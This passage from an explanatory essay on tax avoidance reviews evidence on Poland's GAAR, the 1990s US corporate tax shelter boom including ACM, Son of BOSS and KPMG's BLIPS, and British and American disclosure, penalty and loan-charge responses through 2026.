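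*General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR) and the CIT Gap in Poland* (Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski, 2025) provides much weaker evidence. It correlates the use of the GAAR with the corporate tax gap, the difference between the tax companies should pay and what they do pay. Only one of its four correlations was statistically significant. In years with more GAAR proceedings, the gap was smaller as a share of the economy (a rank correlation of −0.85, with *p* = 0.016). This result is based on seven years of data and would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests, which requires a *p*-value below 0.0125.

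Nobody had measured Poland's corporate tax gap after 2020, so Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski assumed that it was 30 percent of the tax due. Their figure for the gap from 2021 to 2023 is therefore three-sevenths of the tax that companies paid. In 2021, when proceedings peaked at 66, corporate tax revenue fell as a share of the economy, and the assumed gap fell with it. If the GAAR had brought in more tax that year, the calculation would have shown a larger gap.

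### Objections and replies

Poland's first GAAR, adopted in 2003, also raised concerns about vagueness. The country's Constitutional Tribunal struck it down in May 2004 for falling short of the standards of proper legislation, and Poland did not adopt another until 2016. Canadian judges have worried about vagueness too. In one case, Justice Binnie called the GAAR a "weapon" that could seriously disrupt legitimate tax planning unless courts contained it.

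Rowe answered in *Deans Knight* that a GAAR mostly affects well-advised parties who can assess the risk. The prospectus for the 2009 share offering had warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge the deductions. This answer is less persuasive for small businesses. Poland originally exempted tax benefits of up to 100,000 złoty (about $25,000) from its GAAR, but removed that threshold in 2019 over the objections of its national audit office.

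Clearance procedures can reduce uncertainty. A Polish taxpayer can ask for a "security opinion", and the GAAR does not apply to whatever the opinion covers. McBarnet identified a drawback of rulings in general, which also applies here: advisers learn more from each answer about where the limit lies.

Panels address a different worry, that officials will use a broad power however they like. The British panel gives the tax authority an outside view before it acts, and Polish officials can choose to consult an advisory council. A panel of experienced practitioners should know which arrangements the profession considers normal, but it could be too tolerant if aggressive planning has become normal. The British panel did, however, reject a marketed scheme in its gold bullion opinion.

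Another objection is that taxpayers can supply a business purpose on paper. An adviser who knows that the test is "primary purpose" can fill the file with memos about efficiency and growth. Lowering the threshold to "one of the main purposes" makes this harder, because the taxpayer then has to show that tax was not a main purpose. Australia's rule also gives such memos less weight because it relies on outward facts. Where there is a separate abuse test, as in Canada, a genuine business purpose may keep a transaction from reaching that test. If the transaction does reach it, the business purpose may not save it if its result defeats the law.

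Critics also point out that authorities seldom use GAARs. Poland opened only six proceedings in the first two years of its GAAR and 222 by September 2024. Of these 222, 86 concerned corporate tax. Officials had issued decisions in 168 cases, and 134 decisions had survived an appeal. The Polish authority doesn't publish how much money these cases brought in.

Few cases could mean that the GAAR deters people or that officials are afraid to use it, as Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel was afraid to use its accounting override. Cowx and Kerr's findings favour deterrence, at least on average, because a rule that taxpayers expected officials to ignore should not have changed what companies paid. But companies may also respond to a new GAAR before they know how officials will use it, and some of that response could fade if officials never bring cases.

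## The US corporate tax shelter boom

The United States had no GAAR in the 1990s, and Congress did not write the economic substance doctrine into the Code until 2010. The government relied on specific rules, patches to those rules, and the doctrines that judges had built on *Gregory*. In the 1990s, American companies bought many tax shelters, which were transactions designed mainly to produce tax losses or deductions without a matching economic loss. The law professor Michael Graetz, half joking, defined a shelter as a deal made by clever people that would be foolish without the tax savings. The promoters included investment banks and accounting firms that already worked for these companies.

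### From advice to products

Tax advisers had traditionally started from a client's problem, such as a large gain on the sale of a subsidiary. Promoters in the 1990s instead found a weakness in the tax code, built a transaction around it, and then looked for companies with income to shelter. *The New Market in Corporate Tax Shelters* (Bankman 1999) and the Treasury Department's *The Problem of Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999) both treated shelter promotion as a market with products and customers. One of the five largest accounting firms reportedly kept two databases of about 1,000 "mass market" tax ideas.

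Selling the same scheme repeatedly made sense because most of the cost came before the first sale. Suppose a promoter spends $2 million finding a weakness and drafting the documents, and $100,000 carrying out each sale. To break even, it must charge $2.1 million if it has one client, but only $200,000 per client if it has 20.

A rival could copy the scheme just as cheaply, and the promoter had no enforceable property right in the idea. Promoters therefore made prospective clients sign confidentiality agreements, some of which required million-dollar payments from clients who disclosed the scheme. Secrecy also delayed discovery by the IRS. In 1997, Congress extended the registration requirements for tax shelters to confidential ones. People in the industry told the Treasury Department that promoters would avoid registering by no longer asking for written agreements. Many already relied on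 tacit understandings or required the client to use a law firm that the promoter had chosen.

Other contract terms reduced the buyer's risk. Under a contingent fee, the promoter took a share of the tax saved, sometimes as much as half, and got nothing if the scheme failed. Some promoters refunded their fees or arranged insurance, and some contracts let the parties unwind the deal if the law changed.

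Legal opinions helped companies avoid penalties. A company that substantially understated its tax owed a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment, unless it could show reasonable cause and good faith. A written opinion that the scheme would more likely than not succeed was good evidence of both. In 1994 Congress tightened the test for companies so that an opinion was no longer enough on its own. In 1999 the Treasury Department found that the change had not adequately deterred companies from using tax shelters.

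These protections mattered a great deal to the buyer's calculation. Take a shelter that saves $10 million in tax for a fee of $3 million, and let *q* be the probability that the IRS finds and defeats it. If the fee is not refundable and the 20 percent penalty applies, the buyer gains $7 million on success and loses $5 million on defeat. The expected gain in millions of dollars is

7(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 7 − 12*q*,

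which is negative once *q* exceeds about 58 percent. If the promoter refunds the fee and an opinion removes the penalty, the expected gain is 7(1 − *q*), which stays positive unless defeat is certain. The buyer would still owe interest on the late tax.

Shelters were also becoming less likely to be discovered. The IRS audited 77 percent of companies with assets above $100 million in 1980 but only 35 percent in 1997, partly because growth and inflation had lifted more companies over that threshold. Many companies had also begun to judge their tax departments by the effective tax rate, which is tax as a share of the profit reported to shareholders. If a company reports a profit of $1,000 to both the IRS and its shareholders and pays tax at 35 percent, its effective rate is 35 percent. A shelter that cuts taxable income by $200 without changing the profit reported to shareholders lowers the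 effective rate to 28 percent. Managers therefore preferred shelters that produced losses only on the tax return.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 largely shut down the shelters, such as investments in cattle feeding and jojoba farming, that promoters had been selling to doctors and other well-paid individuals. The Treasury Department suggested that some of the specialists who lost this business began selling shelters to companies instead.

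### Colgate's contingent instalment sale

In 1988, the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive reported capital gains of about $105 million, mostly from selling a subsidiary called Kendall. In May 1989, Merrill Lynch approached Colgate with a scheme to produce a matching capital loss, which Colgate could carry back to 1988 to reclaim the tax on those gains.

The scheme used a rule about basis, the amount a seller subtracts from the price to calculate a gain. When a buyer pays over several years and the price depends on future events, nobody knows at the start how much of each payment is profit. Until 1980, sellers in this position generally could not use the instalment method, which spreads a gain over the years the money arrives. Congress then let them use it and told the Treasury to write regulations for dividing the basis. If the payments had a final date but no maximum amount, the regulations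 divided the basis equally among the years payments could arrive.

If the seller's cost is divided equally across the years but most of the money comes in the first year, the seller reports a large gain followed by losses. This seemed harmless because a single seller would pay tax early and get relief only later. Merrill Lynch's idea was to have one partner report the early gain and another the later loss.

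The Treasury Department illustrated the idea with a partnership that has $1,000 to invest. A foreign partner outside the US tax system contributes $800, an American company $190 and the promoter $10. The partnership buys notes for $1,000 and soon exchanges them for $800 in cash and contingent notes worth $200, whose payments over six years depend on interest rates. It assigns a sixth of its $1,000 basis, or $167, to the first year and reports a $633 gain. It then pays the foreign partner $800 to leave, which leaves the American company with 95 percent of the partnership. The contingent notes are worth $200 but still have a basis of $833, so selling them produces a $633 loss.

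| | Foreign partner | American company | Promoter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | $800 | $190 | $10 |
| Taxable gain in the first year | $507 | $120 | $6 |
| Tax loss on selling the contingent notes | 0 | −$602 | −$32 |
| Net result for tax | +$507 | −$481 | −$25 |
| Real profit or loss, before fees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the U.S. Tax Court's *ACM Partnership v. Comm* (1997), Colgate's assistant treasurer at first saw no business purpose in the partnership and expected borrowing the money to cost more than the investment would earn. The head of Colgate's tax department feared that the deal had too little economic substance. In a July call, Merrill Lynch suggested that the partnership could also buy some of Colgate's own debt, which the company had reasons to restructure. The assistant treasurer's notes of the call include the words "Every single step to be substantiated". Merrill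 Lynch estimated that the partnership would cost $5.3 million after tax and bring $25.5 million in benefits, almost all of which the court attributed to tax.

The resulting partnership, ACM, carried out its main transactions in the following order. The figures come from the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *ACM Partnership v. CIR*.

1. Kannex, a company that the Dutch bank ABN had set up in the Netherlands Antilles, contributed $169.4 million. A Colgate subsidiary contributed $35 million and a Merrill Lynch subsidiary $0.6 million.
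2. On November 3, 1989, ACM bought notes issued by Citicorp. On November 27, it sold $175 million of them for $140 million in cash and a set of contingent notes.
3. ACM subtracted only a sixth of its basis, $29.3 million, from the cash and reported a gain of $110.7 million. Of this, $91.5 million went to Kannex, which owed no tax on it, and $18.9 million went to the Colgate subsidiary.
4. In December, the Colgate subsidiary took some of the contingent notes out of the partnership and sold them for $9.4 million. Their basis was $41.8 million, so it claimed a loss of $32.4 million.
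5. In 1991, Colgate and ACM bought out Kannex. ACM sold the remaining contingent notes for $11 million and reported a loss of $85 million, nearly all of it Colgate's.

After subtracting its share of the early gain, Colgate had claimed losses of just over $98 million. It had actually lost less than $6 million, mostly in the costs of the scheme. The U.S. Tax Court disallowed the losses in 1997 because the transaction lacked economic substance. ACM had held the Citicorp notes for 24 days, earning about $3,500 more than it would have earned by leaving the money in the bank. Colgate's share was $600. It could have recovered its costs on the contingent notes only if interest rates had immediately risen by four or five percentage points and stayed there for five years. An appeals court agreed in 1998 that the large losses were artificial, but it let ACM recognise the actual loss of about $6 million.

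ACM was one of 11 partnerships that Merrill Lynch formed for this purpose within a year, and an ABN affiliate ran the foreign partner in each. Mondaq's *Colgate Gets the Brush Off From the Third Circuit* reports that another client, AlliedSignal, claimed almost $200 million in losses. The IRS announced in 1990 that it would amend the regulations and examine existing deals. It still had to litigate for most of the decade, and the ACM case alone cost the government more than $2 million.

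### Son of BOSS

Promoters sold another family of shelters mainly to wealthy individuals. The first was BOSS ("bond and options sales strategy"), which inflated the basis of shares in a company. The IRS declared BOSS losses invalid in December 1999. The following August, the IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), better known as Notice 2000-44, described similar schemes, which lawyers called Son of BOSS, that inflated the basis of partnership interests.

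A partner's basis normally rises by the cost of whatever the partner contributes. If the partnership also takes over one of the partner's debts, section 752 of the Code reduces the basis by that amount. This keeps partners from counting money the partnership must repay as their own cost. Son of BOSS depended on giving the partnership an obligation that was real but, according to its promoters, did not count under section 752.

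In the version with options, the client buys the right to purchase an asset at a set price and sells someone else a nearly identical right. Suppose the client pays $1,000,000 for the first option and receives $990,000 for the second, a net cost of $10,000. The client then transfers both positions to a partnership and claims a basis of $1,000,000, ignoring the obligation under the option they sold. Promoters could cite *Helmer*, a 1975 Tax Court decision that such an obligation was not a liability for this purpose because the holder might never exercise the option.

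Leaving uncertain obligations out of account makes sense because nobody knows what they will cost, and many will cost nothing. But this obligation was worth almost exactly as much as the asset that came with it. If the option the client had bought paid off, most or all of the money would go to the holder of the option the client had sold.

In the other version in the notice, a lender lends the client $3 million under an agreement that states a principal of only $2 million but charges an inflated interest rate. The extra interest makes the debt worth $3 million. The client puts the cash into a partnership, which takes over the loan, and the client counts only the stated principal as a liability.

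| | Options | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of what the client contributes | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Value of the obligation the partnership takes over | $990,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Amount of the obligation the client counts | 0 | $2,000,000 |
| Basis the client claims | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of the partnership interest | $10,000 | 0 |
| Loss claimed on selling the interest | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

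These figures leave out fees and any real investments the partnership made. In both versions, the client claims a loss of about $1 million without having lost anything.

The accounting firm KPMG sold a form of the loan version called BLIPS. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the shelter industry in 2003 and published emails in which KPMG's tax specialists argued about whether the firm's shelters worked. The head of KPMG's national tax office eventually cut off discussion of one shelter, and the firm went ahead with it, assuming the revenue would outweigh the risk of litigation. The subcommittee found that KPMG had sold BLIPS to 186 people for more than $53 million in fees, or about $285,000 each. It also described how banks supplied the loans and outside lawyers supplied legal opinions. Prosecutors later pursued KPMG over its shelters.

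Some promoters went beyond avoidance by advising clients to realise both the artificial loss and their genuine capital gain inside a trust and report only the small net figure on their own returns. The law required clients to report each gain and loss separately. The IRS warned that anyone who deliberately concealed a gain this way might be committing a crime.

### Variants and official responses

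Notice 2000-44 relied mainly on the principle that a taxpayer can deduct only a genuine loss. A variant of Son of BOSS avoided that argument by not claiming a loss. Suppose an investor owns shares that cost $100,000 and are now worth $1.1 million. The investor contributes them to a partnership along with a pair of options that adds $1 million to the claimed basis. When the partnership is wound up, the investor gets the shares back with a basis of $1.1 million and can sell them without reporting a gain. The IRS (2003) acknowledged that it could not use its arguments about losses against this version, although its other arguments still applied.

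Promoters could also replace the options with short sales, futures or other derivatives. The IRS treated these versions as "substantially similar" to the schemes in the notice, so the notice covered them too. A more elaborate design combined a straddle with several layers of partnerships and a partner who stayed only briefly. According to the IRS's *"Notice 2002-50" Tax Shelter* (2005), it was meant to produce a permanent loss, whereas the silver traders of the 1970s had usually only postponed their gains.

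Promoters did not necessarily invent the schemes in the order in which the IRS published notices about them. KPMG's staff were debating BLIPS in the spring of 1999, months before the IRS published its notice on BOSS. In some cases where one scheme seems to have replaced another, several promoters may therefore have been selling related products at the same time, which the IRS discovered one by one.

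The Treasury eventually changed the basis rules themselves. Regulations described in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2003) made partnerships subject to a provision that reduced basis for contingent obligations. They covered transactions from October 18, 1999, to June 24, 2003, and the Treasury proposed a separate rule for later ones. Unlike most of the anti-avoidance changes in Hines's study, these regulations applied retroactively.

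Company-owned life insurance gives clearer evidence of substitution, because companies redesigned the shelter after each fix. A company would insure its employees' lives, borrow the premiums and deduct the interest, while the policies grew in value untaxed. In 1986, Congress denied the deduction for debt above $50,000 per insured person. Companies responded by insuring more people for smaller amounts. A company that insured 10,000 employees could still deduct the interest on $500 million of debt.

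In 1996, Congress withdrew the deduction for interest on most debt traceable to such policies. The next year, it learned that some businesses planned to insure their customers instead and pay with general borrowing, which nobody could trace to the policies. Congress blocked that too, but did not restrict general borrowing when the insured people were employees. Banks, which routinely borrow heavily, kept buying policies on their staff, and sales rose sharply. By 1999, the administration was asking Congress to change the law again.

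The Treasury Department counted nearly 30 narrow provisions that Congress had passed in the previous few years against perceived abuses. It compared this work to painting the Brooklyn Bridge, where one section needs paint as soon as another is finished. It also worried that the provisions made the tax code more complex, which gave promoters more to exploit.

### How large was the boom?

The best-known estimate, from Bankman, is that corporate shelters cost the government $10 billion a year in the late 1990s, about 5 percent of corporate income tax revenue. The Treasury Department described this estimate as a conjecture based on "unscientific evidence". Opponents of the Treasury's proposals complained in testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee (1999) that officials had cited nothing else. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, also called the evidence for a trend anecdotal and pointed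 out that corporate tax as a share of profits was expected to stay fairly constant.

Corporate tax revenue was rising at the time, but Bankman argued that in a booming economy, revenue and the tax lost to shelters can rise together. The Treasury Department looked instead at the gap between the profits that companies reported to shareholders and those they reported for tax. Pre-tax profits in company accounts averaged 1.25 times taxable income from 1990 to 1994 and reached 1.86 times in 1996. The spread of shelters would widen this gap, but so would faster tax write-offs during an investment boom, or companies exaggerating their profits to shareholders.

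The figures for individual schemes are more reliable. One scheme used real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that pay little tax because they can deduct the dividends they distribute. A bank would put mortgages into a REIT that it controlled and then begin to liquidate it. One provision let the REIT deduct its payments to the bank as dividends, while another let the bank receive them tax-free because they were part of a liquidation. The mortgage interest therefore escaped corporate tax during the liquidation, which could last two years. Mortgages held by closely owned REITs rose from $9 billion in 1995 to $111 billion in 1997.

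Congress closed this loophole in 1998 by making the bank report the payments as dividends. The Treasury Department estimated that the scheme had cost $0.5 billion in 1997 and would have cost about $34 billion over the next ten years without the change. Adding up forecasts like the second figure would exaggerate the losses that shelters actually caused. The forecast also does not measure the net gain from the change, since some banks may have moved to other shelters.

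Graham and Tucker's *Tax shelters and corporate debt policy* (2006) studied companies that the government had accused of sheltering income. An earlier version of the paper used court records and IRS notices claiming unpaid tax to find 44 cases at 43 listed companies, according to Duke Today's *New Study Sheds Light on Corporate Tax Shelters* (2004). Large companies with foreign operations and high research spending were the most likely to use shelters. The median shelter produced deductions of about $1 billion a year, around ten times the total Colgate claimed from ACM. A typical company would have had to borrow 90 percent of the value of its assets to get interest deductions that large.

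The companies in the sample had about a third less debt, relative to their assets, than comparable companies that did not use shelters. Graham and Tucker argue that shelters replaced borrowing as a source of deductions, since a company with little taxable income left gains less from deducting interest. Low debt could also have led companies to use shelters, because a profitable company that borrows little for other reasons has more income to shelter.

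The sample probably overstates the size of a typical shelter, because the IRS has more reason to pursue a large one. It also leaves out shelters that the IRS never found or challenged, but it counts accusations as well as proven cases, and includes UPS, which won its appeal in 2001.

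## Disclosure, penalties and prosecution of promoters

The hypothetical $10 million shelter, with a refundable fee and a legal opinion, offered its buyer an expected gain of 7(1 − *q*) million dollars, where *q* is the chance that the IRS defeats the shelter. A patch makes one such scheme worthless. From 2000, the US government also tried to raise *q* for shelters in general, make losing more expensive, and make selling shelters less attractive, all of which it could do without knowing what the next scheme would be.

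### The American measures

Congress had required promoters to register some shelters since 1984, but the penalty for not registering was small. In a 1998 memo that the Senate subcommittee later published, a KPMG tax partner argued that the firm should not register a shelter called OPIS. An average sale brought in $360,000 in fees and exposed KPMG to a penalty of at most $31,000.

In February 2000, the Treasury began requiring companies to disclose "listed transactions" on their tax returns. These are schemes that the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance, along with anything "substantially similar". Notice 2000-44 added Son of BOSS to the list that August. But most Son of BOSS buyers were individuals, who did not have to disclose listed transactions until 2002.

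Listing a scheme also warned buyers and their advisers that the IRS would fight it, but promoters still had other designs to sell. The IRS's *“Notice 2002-65” Tax Shelter* (2005) describes one that the IRS identified in October 2002. The scheme ran a straddle through an S corporation, a company whose profits and losses pass to its shareholders for tax purposes.

In October 2004, Congress set much larger penalties.

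| Conduct involving a listed transaction | Penalty under the 2004 Act |
|---|---|
| Individual doesn't disclose it | $100,000 |
| Company doesn't disclose it | $200,000 |
| Buyer loses, having disclosed | 20% of the tax at stake |
| Buyer loses, not having disclosed | 30% of the tax at stake |
| Promoter doesn't report it | $200,000 or half the fees, whichever is more (75% if intentional) |
| Promoter withholds its client list | $10,000 a day after a grace period |

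KPMG sold BLIPS for about $53 million, so under these rules its penalty for not reporting the shelter could have reached $26.5 million, or nearly $40 million if the failure was intentional. Buyers also faced a harder choice between hiding a shelter and disclosing it. A company that hid the $10 million shelter and lost would owe $3.2 million in penalties. The expected gain from hiding it, in millions of dollars, would therefore be 7(1 − *q*) − 3.2*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 69 percent. A company that disclosed the shelter could still avoid the penalty with a good enough legal opinion, but it would have alerted the IRS. The Act also kept the tax year open for audit until at least a year after the IRS received the missing information.

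The fixed penalties were too harsh for some small businesses, which could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars for not reporting a plan that had saved them much less. In 2010, Congress replaced the fixed amounts with a penalty of 75 percent of the tax saved, subject to a minimum and a maximum.

In May 2004, the IRS offered Son of BOSS buyers a settlement that required them to give up all the claimed tax benefits and, in most cases, pay a penalty of 10 or 20 percent. By March 2005, it had collected more than $3.2 billion from over 1,100 taxpayers. The recovery was large, but it provides little evidence about deterrence because the buyers had bought their shelters years earlier.

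Some buyers who held out did better. The IRS normally has three years to assess tax, or six if the taxpayer left out more than a quarter of their gross income. In *Home Concrete* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inflating the basis of an asset did not count as leaving out income. The IRS had therefore acted too late, and these taxpayers kept the money. Congress changed the time limit in 2015 for later cases.

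### The KPMG case

In August 2005, KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax from 1996 to 2002 through BLIPS, OPIS and similar shelters. These shelters produced at least $11 billion in false losses. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, made up of $228 million in restitution, $128 million in fees it had earned and a $100 million civil penalty for failing to register the shelters. It also closed its tax practice for wealthy individuals, stopped selling prepackaged tax products and accepted an outside monitor.

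Under this deferred prosecution agreement, the government filed a criminal charge against KPMG but promised to drop it if the firm complied, and it dropped the charge in 2007. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed after prosecutors indicted it in 2002, and convicting KPMG might have removed another of the few firms able to audit the largest companies.

Prosecuting individuals proved harder. A judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees because the government had pressured the firm to stop paying their legal fees. A jury convicted three other defendants in 2008. Prosecutors also reached agreements with other firms, including Deutsche Bank, which paid $554 million in 2010, and Ernst & Young, which paid $123 million in 2013.

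It's hard to say which of these measures did most to end the boom, because they came close together and affected the same firms and clients. Share prices also fell sharply after 2000, which left people with fewer gains to shelter, and the Enron scandal made boards and auditors more cautious. But KPMG's admitted conduct ended in 2002, so the penalties Congress passed in 2004 can't have stopped it. The Senate investigation began only in late 2002, so the disclosure rules, the IRS's demands for client lists and the general change in mood are likelier causes.

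### Disclosure and early payment in Britain

Britain introduced its own regime, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), in August 2004. A promoter has to report a scheme to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, within days of offering it. HMRC issues a reference number, which each client enters on their tax return. Under the American rules, the IRS mostly learned about shelters when buyers filed their returns, whereas HMRC could learn about a scheme before many people had used it and ask ministers to change the law.

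HMRC credited disclosure with helping to close avoidance opportunities worth more than £12 billion by 2012, although that estimate depends on how much tax people would otherwise have avoided. Disclosure did not resolve disputes over schemes people had already used. In 2012, the National Audit Office counted 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. Clients usually kept the disputed tax while their cases were open, so delay benefited them even if they expected to lose.

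Until 2014, people who used a tax avoidance scheme could generally keep the disputed tax until the dispute was settled. Parliament then allowed HMRC to send users of disclosed schemes an "accelerated payment notice", which requires them to pay the disputed tax within about 90 days. If the taxpayer later wins, HMRC returns the money with interest. The notice doesn't affect the chance of winning, but it removes the reason to delay. People who spent the money years ago may have to raise it again.

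Britain has also gradually increased the pressure on promoters. Since 2017, anyone who enables a scheme that HMRC defeats can owe a penalty equal to their fee, even if they reported the scheme. Since 2024, a promoter who keeps selling a scheme after HMRC orders it to stop commits a crime. These penalties work best against firms like KPMG, which have reputations and assets to lose, whereas a promoter operating through an offshore company can close it and open another.

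### The loan charge

The offshore-trust loan schemes that Li and colleagues modelled survived several of these measures. In December 2010, the government announced that it would tax such loans to employees as pay. Promoters then added steps between the employer and the loan, or sold versions for contractors whom they treated as self-employed.

In 2016, the government announced a charge on the loans themselves rather than keep trying to describe each version. Under the loan charge, any such loan made since April 1999 and still unpaid on April 5, 2019 counted as income. Moore Kingston Smith's *HMRC loan charge review* notes that HMRC had intended the charge to push people to settle before it took effect.

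By then, the Supreme Court had ruled in a 2017 case about Rangers football club that money an employer paid into such a trust was taxable pay from the start. HMRC could in principle have collected this tax under existing law years earlier, but it had let the deadline pass for many workers and tax years.

The charge could be severe because it taxed many years of loans as one year's income. Suppose a contractor had a salary of £8,000 and received £20,000 a year in loans for four years. At 2014–15 rates, income tax on the loans would have been £3,600 a year, or £14,400 in total. If the contractor was earning £30,000 by 2018–19, adding the £80,000 of loans to that year's income would have cost about £30,700 in tax.

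After protests from MPs and the people affected, an independent review in 2019 led the government to exempt loans made before December 9, 2010. The dispute continued, and HMRC confirmed that ten people facing the charge had taken their own lives. A second review, by the tax adviser Ray McCann, reported in 2025. According to HM Treasury's *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025 and Government Response* (2025), the government accepted all but one of his recommendations.

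The resulting 2026 settlement scheme calculates tax at the rates for the years in which people received the loans. HMRC then subtracts the promoter's fees, up to £10,000 for each year, and a further £5,000 overall, and charges no late payment interest. The total reduction can't exceed £70,000, but HMRC expects more than 80 percent of those eligible to be unaffected by this cap. *New loan charge settlement opportunity*, from Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), gives an example with the same salary and yearly loan as the contractor above and a promoter's fee of £5,000 a year. Tax and National Insurance on the loan plus the fee would come to about £7,600 a year, or £30,400 over four years. Subtracting £20,000 in fees and the further £5,000 leaves roughly £5,400.

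The state is in effect refunding the fees that people paid to promoters, and the promoters keep the money. People who held out until 2026 also did better than many who had settled. HMRC's *Find out about the Loan Charge Settlement Scheme* extends the terms to settlements made after June 1, 2021 only if the person still owes money. LITRG (2026) wanted the government to include people who had paid in full. The generous terms may encourage users of future schemes to wait too. But the government had few good options by then, because 37,000 people had unpaid liabilities, according to Moore Kingston Smith. A bill for £3,600 after the first year would have been easier to collect, and might have persuaded the contractor to leave the scheme.

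McCann also criticised how disclosure worked for ordinary clients, some of whom took the HMRC reference number as a sign of approval. His recommendations, listed in *Independent loan charge government response*, included replacing the notification with a certificate to the client stating plainly that the scheme is tax avoidance.

### Easements and small insurers

In the United States, promoters turned to two tax reliefs that Congress had deliberately created. One was the rule for small insurance companies that the Texas eye surgeon in *Patel* used. Such companies are called micro-captives when they have the same owner as the businesses they insure. The other was the deduction for conservation easements, which lets landowners deduct the value they lose by permanently giving up the right to develop their land.

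In a syndicated easement, a promoter sells shares in a partnership that owns land. Suppose investors pay $4 million in total. An appraiser claims that the land could have held a resort and that the development rights are worth $20 million. The partnership gives up those rights, and the investors deduct $20 million, which saves them $7.4 million at a 37 percent tax rate. Son of BOSS depended on an odd reading of the Code, but this scheme depends on the appraisal, which the IRS has to challenge one property at a time.

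In December 2016, the IRS listed syndicated easements that promoters marketed as producing deductions of at least two and a half times the investment. Although the 2004 penalties were in force, deductions from syndicated easements rose from about $6 billion in 2016 to more than $9 billion in 2018, by IRS figures. They might have risen faster without the listing, but disclosure and its penalties weren't enough to stop the increase.

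The courts then stopped the IRS from using its quickest way of requiring disclosure, which was to list transactions by issuing notices. These notices imposed new duties, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before doing that.

- In May 2021, the Supreme Court allowed an adviser, CIC Services, to challenge the IRS's micro-captive notice without first breaking it and paying a penalty. A lower court set the notice aside the next year.
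- In March 2022, an appeals court ruled in *Mann Construction* that another listing notice was invalid because the IRS had skipped public comment.
- In November 2022, the Tax Court applied the same reasoning to the easement notice in *Green Valley Investors*.

None of these rulings approved the schemes. The Treasury replaced the notices with regulations, which covered easements from October 2024 and micro-captives from January 2025. The micro-captive rules use numerical thresholds. For example, an insurer that has paid out less than 30 percent of its premiums in claims may fall into the listed category if it has also lent money back to its owner's businesses. An adviser can aim for 31 percent to avoid this category, although the insurer may still have to report under a wider category for suspicious transactions.

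Going through public comment takes time. In March 2024, the Treasury proposed listing a scheme that uses charitable remainder annuity trusts, which pay someone a fixed income and then give what is left to charity. It issued the final regulations in July 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Final Rules Identify Certain CRATs as ‘Listed Transactions’*). A later administration can also change course. In 2026, the IRS proposed to withdraw disclosure regulations on certain partnership transactions between related parties.

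In December 2022, Congress dealt with easements more directly by denying most partnerships the deduction if it exceeds two and a half times what the partners invested. At a 37 percent rate, a dollar invested can then save at most 92.5 cents of federal income tax, however high the appraisal, so an investor who wants only the tax saving loses money. Prosecutors also won convictions against two leading promoters, Jack Fisher and James Sinnott, whose deals had produced more than $1.3 billion in fraudulent deductions. In January 2024, a judge sentenced them to 25 and 23 years in prison. The limit covers only easements, however, and some promoters have since offered deductions for donating the land itself.

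### Wall Street's tax strategies in 2026

On July 21, 2026, Treasury and IRS officials told tax professionals at a meeting in New York that they were examining investment products with tax results that seemed "too good to be true". Several of these products involved exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. On September 28, the IRS and Treasury issued Notice 2026-62, which described the strategies and asked for comments, and Revenue Ruling 2026-20, which set out how the IRS would tax one of them.

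The strategy in the ruling, often called a 351 conversion, combines two provisions. Section 351 of the Code lets people exchange property for shares in a company they control as a group, without paying tax on a gain. If they contribute a portfolio of securities, it must already be diversified. Under the usual test, no single issuer makes up more than 25 percent of the portfolio, and the top five make up no more than 50 percent (Almazora, 2026, *IRS targets 351 ETF conversions in new guidance on tax strategies*).

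The second provision, section 852(b)(6), came from a 1986 reform in which Congress began taxing companies when they gave shareholders assets that had risen in value. K&L Gates' *IRS and Treasury Discuss Current Issues With ETFs and Tax Aware Strategies* (2026) explains that Congress exempted mutual funds, probably so that one investor's withdrawal would not leave the others with a tax bill. The first American ETF appeared in 1993. ETFs use the exemption constantly because large banks and brokers, called authorised participants, exchange baskets of securities for ETF shares and back again. These exchanges keep the share price close to the value of the fund's assets.

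Suppose an investor owns $10 million of shares that cost $2 million and wants to move the money into different companies. Selling would trigger tax on an $8 million gain.

1. The investor contributes the old shares to a new ETF and receives $10 million of ETF shares. Under section 351, no tax is due.
2. An authorised participant contributes $10 million of the securities that the ETF actually wants, and also receives ETF shares.
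3. Soon afterwards, the authorised participant returns its ETF shares and receives the investor's old shares. Under section 852(b)(6), the ETF owes no tax on the $8 million gain.

| | Sell and reinvest | 351 conversion as marketed | 351 conversion under the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain taxed now | $8 million | 0 | $8 million |
| Tax now, at 23.8 percent | $1.9 million | 0 | $1.9 million |
| Gain still untaxed | 0 | $8 million | 0 |

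The investor now owns a fund with a different portfolio and owes nothing until they sell the ETF shares. If they keep the shares until they die, their heirs can generally sell them without paying tax on the gain.

The ruling treats the ETF as a conduit. On this view, the investor made a taxable swap of the old shares with the authorised participant and then put the new ones into the fund. The IRS reached that result without a change to the Code, using doctrines that judges developed after *Gregory*. Law360's *Novel ETF Strategies Were Marketed, Treasury Official Says* reports an official's explanation that existing rules had not directly addressed the transaction.

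The notice covers other strategies too. A "box spread" ETF combines options to produce a nearly fixed return, like interest, and hands over the options in kind to avoid a taxable gain. Leeds (2024) analysed one such fund almost two years before the notice. Other funds switch between ETFs to avoid receiving dividends. Some use derivatives to pair ordinary losses with capital gains. A $100 loss deducted at 37 percent and a $100 gain taxed at 23.8 percent cancel economically but save $13.20 in tax, which matches the 13-point difference RSM describes. The investment firm AQR popularised a strategy of this kind, according to *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026).

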